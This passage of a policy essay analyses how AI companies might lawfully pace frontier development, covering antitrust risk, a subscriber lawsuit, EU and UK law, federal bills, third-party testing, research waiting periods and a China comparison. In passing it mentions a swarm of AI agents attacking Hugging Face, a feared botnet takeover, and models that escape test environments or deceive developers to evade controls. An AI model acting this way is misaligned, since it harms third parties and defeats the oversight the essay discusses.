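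The engineers' rule covered a whole profession permanently, while an AI pause could be short and apply only after a model failed a test. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to such a pause, especially because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But judges using the rule of reason compare effects on competition, and protecting bystanders isn't one. The hazard externality is therefore a rather weak defence in court, even though it is perhaps the public's best reason to want a pause.

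Companies would have a better case if they could show that their agreement helped customers. For example, businesses might buy more AI if they could trust a shared safety test. That argument would support an agreement to use the same test or to tell each other about accidents, but it is much harder to make for an agreement not to release anything until spring.

### From voluntary pausing to a contract

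Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what the companies promise and to whom. Felstead works out the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the companies promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may put pressure on them to pause | Low, because they have made no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises the same outside auditor that it will pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Considerable, but easier to defend |
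| Pausing agreement | They promise each other to have their models tested, report failures and pause | High, since a court could treat it as illegal *per se* |
| Legal requirement | They have to obey a law | None |

If companies pause voluntarily, a rival can still carry on whenever it likes. A contract addresses this problem but creates legal risk. As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause hold (commitment, notice of failures, verification and consequences for cheating) are also evidence that an agreement exists. For example, a log showing that every company stopped on the same day would reassure all of them, but a plaintiff would also want it as evidence. A cautious lawyer would therefore want to remove these features, even though they make the agreement worth signing.

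The mutual auditor is an attempted compromise in which each company signs a separate contract and an independent auditor applies objective tests that leave little room for discretion. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court may treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the companies. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had colluded, although each had dealt separately with the retailer Toys "R" Us. Each had agreed to limit what it sold to discount warehouse clubs on the understanding that its competitors would do the same. A joint pause is attractive because each company makes the same kind of promise to hold back if its competitors do.

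OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it, but even this promise could create legal problems. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but that it would need the rival's consent to help, and that a court might see the resulting arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

Other kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, has an arrangement for its members to share information. Its members then included those two companies, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Miller, a lawyer writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people assume. That is probably true of testing and incident reports,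 but neither slows anyone down. If companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, that would be illegal price fixing even if they did it to pay for safety research.

### September 2026

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI progress was likely to move faster than government action. Their statement had no legal force, so a company that followed the suggestion would have had no protection from an antitrust suit.

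Nine days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

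Under Amodei's plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research.

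He also saw the legal problem, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The replies came the same day. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Day (2026) in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, Fortune reported.

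Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

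### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the name used in the case for Musk's AI company). They want to represent everyone in the country with a paid subscription to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. They are seeking treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

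According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or inside witnesses and rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about talks was the confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver, arguing that if Amodei thought one was necessary, the companies knew they were coordinating. They say Altman's decision not to wait for a waiver shows intent.

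They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They may not need to, because a sincere belief that competition is dangerous didn't help the engineers in *Professional Engineers*. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

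One weak point in the case is whether there was an agreement at all. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Musk's three-word reply leaves open what he would slow down, by how much and for how long. Altman specifically promised to admit evaluators, which limits nobody's output. Amodei wrote that limits on pace would need government support, so his essay reads more like a proposal than a deal.

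The plaintiffs would also have to prove harm, by showing that models improved more slowly because of an agreement and estimating what that cost a subscriber. METR's November estimate of time horizons shows no obvious slowdown, and a small slowdown would be hard to detect even with access to internal data.

Records of the companies' private talks could help the plaintiffs more than anything said in public, and the plaintiffs can demand them if a judge lets the case go ahead. Notes about test methods would probably do the companies little damage, but notes about training schedules or release dates could do a lot. Companies holding such talks now would be wise to avoid those subjects.

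As of late September, no court had ruled on the plaintiffs' complaint. Defendants who waive formal service usually get up to 60 days to respond, and a judge may then take months to decide whether to dismiss the case. A final judgment is therefore unlikely before 2027. Even if the suit fails, it may discourage agreements in the meantime. In his November essay, Amodei described Anthropic's new measures as "voluntary and unilateral", which is also the safest description under section 1.

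### Europe and the United Kingdom

A pause among these companies would also affect European customers, so American approval alone wouldn't be enough. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, which describes a joint pause almost exactly. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

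European law is more open to justifications, however. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves enough competition. The EU also exempts some joint research outright, but a regulation that Felstead quotes justifies this by citing the benefits of more, and more effective, research, so a pause would have to rely on the general defence.

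British law is similar, and British regulators have already dealt with a comparable problem in environmental agreements. In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance saying that, for agreements that combat climate change, it would count the benefit to all UK consumers instead of just those who buy the product. It also said it would not fine companies that had discussed an agreement with it beforehand and heard no objection. Similar guidance for AI would let companies count the protection of bystanders as a benefit, which American courts probably wouldn't allow.

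### Guidance, exemptions and conveners

The American antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, could publish guidance of their own. In 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the revision was under way. Several public submissions to the inquiry ask the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI companies, but the agencies have apparently not issued new guidelines yet. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still discussing guidance as something the agencies might provide.

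The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts about AI companies that agree to slow down. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, but many thought agency guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert preferred guidance partly because the agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

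A letter would be quick and could set useful limits. But it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or subscribers, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. Guidance seems sufficient for joint testing and incident reports, which already have a good chance of being upheld under the rule of reason. It offers much less reassurance for an agreement to stop work.

An exemption passed by Congress could stop private suits, but only for the conduct it covers. Amodei asked for a waiver that would cover certain conversations. If it covered only those, the companies could lawfully discuss a pause but could still break the law by agreeing to one. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

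The government could also bring the companies together. It did so for the White House accord, but the accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development, and a White House invitation doesn't protect companies from antitrust suits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. No one has tested whether it could support an AI pause, and Trump has shown no interest in trying.

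| Remedy | What it could protect | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a business review letter | Joint testing and incident reports, perhaps a pause triggered by failed tests | States and customers |
| Narrow exemption from Congress | Whatever Congress lists | Anyone, over conduct outside the list |
| Government convener without special powers | Nothing in itself | Federal agencies, states and customers |
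| Approval under the Defense Production Act | An agreement the president has approved | Anyone, but the companies would have a defence |
| Law that makes slowing compulsory | Everything the law requires | Nobody, over conduct the law requires |

### The case against an exemption

Opponents suspect the companies want protection from competition. The Trump administration describes their request as "moat-digging". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

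Ferguson's complaint isn't quite fair. Companies that expect a law to take years could reasonably want permission to cooperate in the meantime. A pause that covered only the leaders would also do little to protect them from competition, because everyone else could use the time to catch up. It would protect them better if it covered newcomers too, or if the companies used their meetings to fix prices, divide up customers or set researchers' pay.

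The opponents have a stronger argument from history. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long record of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. They had presented their cooperation as a way to reduce smog, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether it was speeding up the work or slowing it down.

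Another objection is that the companies have a stake in where the limit is set. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Competitors who negotiate a limit in private will tend to choose one that is acceptable to them, even if it leaves bystanders in danger.

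These objections are strong against a broad exemption but less convincing against one that covers only pauses triggered by an outside evaluator's tests. Congress could require the companies to publish the agreement, admit any developer on equal terms, avoid discussing prices and hiring at their meetings, and let a government observer attend. The exemption could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Such an agreement would still reflect the companies' own idea of an acceptable risk, but it could slow work on a dangerous model sooner than a statute could.

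A law that made slowing compulsory would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also cover companies that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement. Congress had made little progress on AI legislation by the end of November, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders want a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

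## Writing government rules that bind every developer

A badly drafted law can cover the wrong companies, or delay public releases without slowing research inside the companies. Drafters must decide which companies to cover, what to require of them, who checks compliance, what the government may block, and when in a model's development each duty begins.

### Whom to cover

Most drafters start with computing power, because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before the run begins. The usual estimate of the operations required is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens the model trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, California's main AI safety law, and 12 times the 10²⁵ threshold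 at which the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If they needed only a third as much each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall outside California's law, though it would be just as dangerous. A capability threshold would avoid this problem, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. A reasonable compromise is to use computing power to determine which companies must test their models, and the test results to determine what else those companies must do. Amodei proposed a scheme of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026.

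Critics suspect that large companies want regulation because it shuts out small ones. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The worry makes sense for any rule that costs the same regardless of a company's size. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.01%.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also sets duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

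Exemptions answer most of the objection, but a revenue threshold can miss a dangerous company. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. That gap is tolerable for disclosure duties. But a limit on the speed of research should use a threshold based on a developer's computing power or its models' capability. Otherwise, a rich laboratory with no customers could advance faster than every developer the rule covers.

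Companies can also capture a law by making it weak, and exempting small companies does not prevent this. In June, OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal explained how to override state laws in far more detail than how to define thresholds, measure risk or set up the bodies that would assess it.

### Disclosure laws

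The rules now in force mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that provision.

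| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
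| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can tell a provider to restrict or withdraw it |

Anthropic currently takes in $1 million in revenue about every six and a half minutes, so a California fine would hurt it mainly through publicity. Three percent of a year's revenue at that rate is about $2.4 billion.

These laws probably make AI a little safer by making voluntary promises legally binding. A company that publishes a framework and ignores it now breaks the law in California. But the company writes the framework itself and may loosen it if it publishes its reasons. The EU goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the systemic risks they find.

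The reach of a reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. The EU's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A model that escapes its test environment and does no damage may not qualify. California's list is better on this point because it includes cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The institute thinks uncertainty about what must be reported may be part of the reason.

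Disclosure rules barely affect the pace of AI development. Even if the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, the company could keep using it elsewhere to develop the next one.

### Who does the testing

Amodei's June essay calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, in addition to disclosure. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency modelled on the FAA, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

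Aviation is an awkward model for AI regulation. The FAA requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and engineers can calculate whether a design meets that standard. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. An agency would also struggle to hire people because AI companies can pay them far more.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggest a way around the second problem in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in four steps:

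1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer has to buy supervision from one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects the developer and can penalise it.
4. The government audits the private regulators, and takes away the licence of any that fall short.

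Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, so the rules could keep up with the technology without a new statute each time. But the regulators could also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to risky ones. The government is supposed to prevent such leniency by checking outcomes. That works for frequent accidents, but a private regulator could let its clients take a 1% annual risk of catastrophe for decades and still have a perfect record.

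How evaluators are chosen and paid affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Copying this for AI would be harder because only a few organisations can test a frontier model, but a central fund and random rechecks would work even with only three evaluators.

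The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would only require them to register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

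A law could also require every company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Evaluators see models before release, and any limit on what a company does internally would be very hard to enforce without them. Their presence alone would not slow companies down.

### What the government may block

Tests improve safety much more if someone can act on a bad result. The leaked draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

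The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the nonprofits behind the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

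"Imminent" may be the most important word in the draft. If evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model could help someone cause $50 billion in damage within a year, the expected loss is $5 billion, yet a judge could reasonably find that no harm is imminent.

Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the company, which can't train or release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. The company, rather than the public, then bears the consequences of doubt and delay. A licence required only for release affects safety much more than the pace of development, because companies can continue their internal work. If they also needed a licence for training, each review could delay the next model. Licensing also gives officials the most power and newcomers the most reason to fear the rules.

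Anthropic has reason to want a court involved. Hashim says "a capricious executive branch" has targeted the company, and an official who can block any model can also punish a disfavoured company. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an "unacceptable risk", under a defined administrative process. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. A workable compromise might let an agency stop a model for 30 days on its own authority, then require it to convince a court. This would protect the public while the case was argued and limit the damage a vindictive official could do.

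### Limiting the speed of automated research

Nothing yet directly limits how fast companies use AI to build better AI. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period.

As a simplified example, suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days. If its researchers must wait 90 days to use each new model, they are always working with the previous one. If each model makes research only 5% faster, the rule slows them slightly. If each model doubles the speed of research, the rule halves their speed. So the rule slows development most when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when going too fast is most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since if they are right, the rule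 would hardly slow development.

Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, the wait would apply only to "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a string of minor updates and never have to wait. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait.

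The AI Futures Project set out several stronger designs in August:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers until the government had something better ready.
- **Shares of computing power.** At least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research.
- **Older models only.** Companies could use AI in research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
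- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a monthly maximum.

Auditors can check shares of computing power fairly objectively, but they would have trouble telling safety research from capability research. The project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be paying for research that its rivals could also use. To close another loophole, companies would promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

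The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5%. The effect may therefore be closer to that of a 10% limit on every developer in Gan's model, which left a 52% chance of catastrophe. This comparison doesn't count the benefit of so much extra safety research.

A risk limit most directly addresses what people care about, but it is the hardest to get right. The project's example allows each of three companies about a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, which adds up to 40% over 17 months. If the companies slowed down and took 30 months, each staying just under the limit, the total would reach 60%. The monthly limit therefore has to fall as the period gets longer. In August the project called this approach its best guess at an ideal system, but by December it was advising against it for now. Assessors would have to resist pressure from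 the companies, and a hostile government could use their estimates against a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power applies to everyone equally.

| Rule | Effect on pace | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Almost none | Slightly safer |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block release | Later releases, but research continues | Safer for the public, less so for accidents inside the company |
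| Evaluators inside companies | None directly | Safer if a regulator acts on their reports |
| Licence before training | Slower, by the length of each review | Depends on the standard for getting a licence |
| Waiting period for research use | Slower, most of all when progress is fastest | Safer if people use the time for safety work |
| Limit on computing power for research | Much slower | Safer, especially with a minimum for safety research |

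### When a rule makes things worse

Slowing an industry down can do more harm than good. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines when this happens, using a model race much like the one volunteers later played in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Two developers compete for a prize *B*. A careful developer moves one step per round and needs *W* rounds to finish, while a careless one moves *s* steps per round but has a probability *p* of losing its gains in a setback.

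If the race is short, the prize matters much more than anything the developers earn along the way. Two careful developers then each earn *B*/2*W* per round on average. Two careless ones finish sooner and each earn (1 − *p*)·*s·B*/2*W*. The careful pair does better if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a developer doesn't choose for the pair. Suppose it is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival. If it is careful, it shares the prize with the first and loses to the second, for an average of *B*/4*W*. If it is careless, it beats the first and shares with the second, for an average of (1 − *p*)·3*s·B*/4*W*. So it chooses care only if

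*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When careless developers move one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the two risk cutoffs are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take care without a rule. Between the two, they take too little care, and a rule helps them all. Below 33%, a rule requiring everyone to take care leaves developers worse off, because it delays gains that were worth the risk. In longer races, Han and colleagues found conditions in which developers are too cautious and a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

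This is a good argument for exempting low-risk uses of AI but a much weaker one against regulating frontier models, because the calculation counts only what developers gain and lose. If each setback also caused outsiders harm equal to three times the value of the prize, the lower cutoff would fall from 33% to about 8%.

Rules can also backfire when they end. During a long pause, companies could stockpile unused chips and then train much larger models as soon as it ended. The AI Futures Project calls this excess computing power "dry tinder". A limit that rose gradually would be safer than one that expired on a fixed date.

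### Where federal law stands

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models. The White House has moved towards vetting models through an executive order. Amodei welcomed the order in June as a step towards a greater role for government, but according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted it to go further and make testing mandatory. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September did not make it mandatory either.

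Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could decide which tests to run and what counts as passing, which every other proposal here depends on. It would affect the race only if companies had to follow its standards. American stockbrokers, for example, follow the rules of FINRA, a private body, largely because federal law makes them join it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July with support from both parties. The bill grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, so it is mainly a safety bill and would do little about the pace of AI development.

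Senators have several AI bills but have not agreed on one. In September, negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, but Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on either (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

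Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this in mid-September with his AI Emergency Button Act and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September a Republican blocked a safety-review bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, by objecting to it. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Because a single objection is enough to block unanimous consent, neither failure shows how a full vote would have gone.

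Anthropic's draft leaked on 16 October. Six weeks later, Amodei published five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on automated research, and moderating how fast capabilities advance across the industry. They differ from the draft on nearly every point that its critics attacked:

| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
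|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Ground for blocking a model | Imminent risk above a fixed level of harm | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, under a defined process |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly overridden | Mostly allowed |

Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research, and Anthropic had already said it would revise the wording on state laws. But the draft was a bill that a lobbyist could hand to a legislator, while the November principles are an outline in an essay. A legislator who wants to know which one Anthropic will fight for could ask the company to turn the principles into legal text.

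Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever the Democrats pass once they control Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with the Democrats.

### Whether states may go further

Nearly every federal proposal raises the question of whether federal law should override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would be costly and confusing. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI for ten years without creating federal rules to replace it, and the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1.

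Newer proposals to override state AI laws offer something in return. The House draft from June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but leave state child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

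The complaint that state rules conflict is fairly weak for disclosure, since New York largely copied California's rules. It would be stronger if one state required a 60-day wait and another a 90-day wait, though a company could comply with both by waiting 90 days.

The main argument against preemption is that a federal law could be out of date within a year, and Congress might take several more years to amend it. The leaked draft made this problem worse because it never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Amodei now says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Mowshowitz would accept only very narrow preemption of frontier rules. If Congress needs some preemption to pass a bill, it could override state laws only on the duties the federal law imposes, and only for two or three years.

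### Would a national rule hand the lead to China?

An American rule on research cannot bind a laboratory in Beijing, so critics conclude that slowing American research would let China win. Whether they are right depends on how long the slowdown lasts, how large the American lead is, and how much of China's progress depends on America's.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead in raw capability is about four to eight months, which fits Epoch AI's average of seven. But Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so the project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

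A 60- to 90-day waiting period looks acceptable by that standard. If it delayed American companies by five months at the most advanced stage and China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would shrink to two months. If China also slowed because it had less to copy, the lead would shrink less. A three-year pause by the United States alone would clearly eliminate the lead. To help protect the lead, a law could let the regulator shorten the wait if Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones.

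Racing also protects the American lead less than it seems to. American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so a breakthrough could reach China soon after it happened. Spending time on security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most.

The government can also slow China directly. Amodei wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation. Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to rival countries, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the same limits on chipmaking equipment. Chip controls probably delay China, but they also encourage it to make more of its own chips, like the ones Meituan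 used.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk "very small", and he says little about other countries in his November essay. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. If Lifland is right, a domestic rule can only be a first step towards an agreement with China, and the two governments have barely started work on one. Amodei mentions steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

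An international agreement to slow down would need much stronger checks than a domestic law, because a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can. Inspectors would have to count the chips in known data centres and look for undeclared data centres. They could also monitor the connections between servers. Training a large model on thousands of chips usually moves far more data between them than answering customers' questions does, so a device on the network might detect forbidden training without revealing what the model was learning. The AI Futures Project wants governments to start developing such equipment now. In the meantime, a domestic speed limit would let American inspectors practise telling permitted work from forbidden work at companies that have to let them in.

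## Using liability, insurance, taxes and public contracts

A regulator who limits how fast companies develop AI needs a fair idea of the right speed. Liability, insurance, taxes and public contracts leave that decision to the companies but change how much they pay for harm or earn by moving fast. Someone still has to estimate the danger, though it may be a jury or an insurer instead of an agency.

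### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim has to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it causes, even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of someone blasting dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger. Both have to pay for the injuries they cause, because these activities are dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way.

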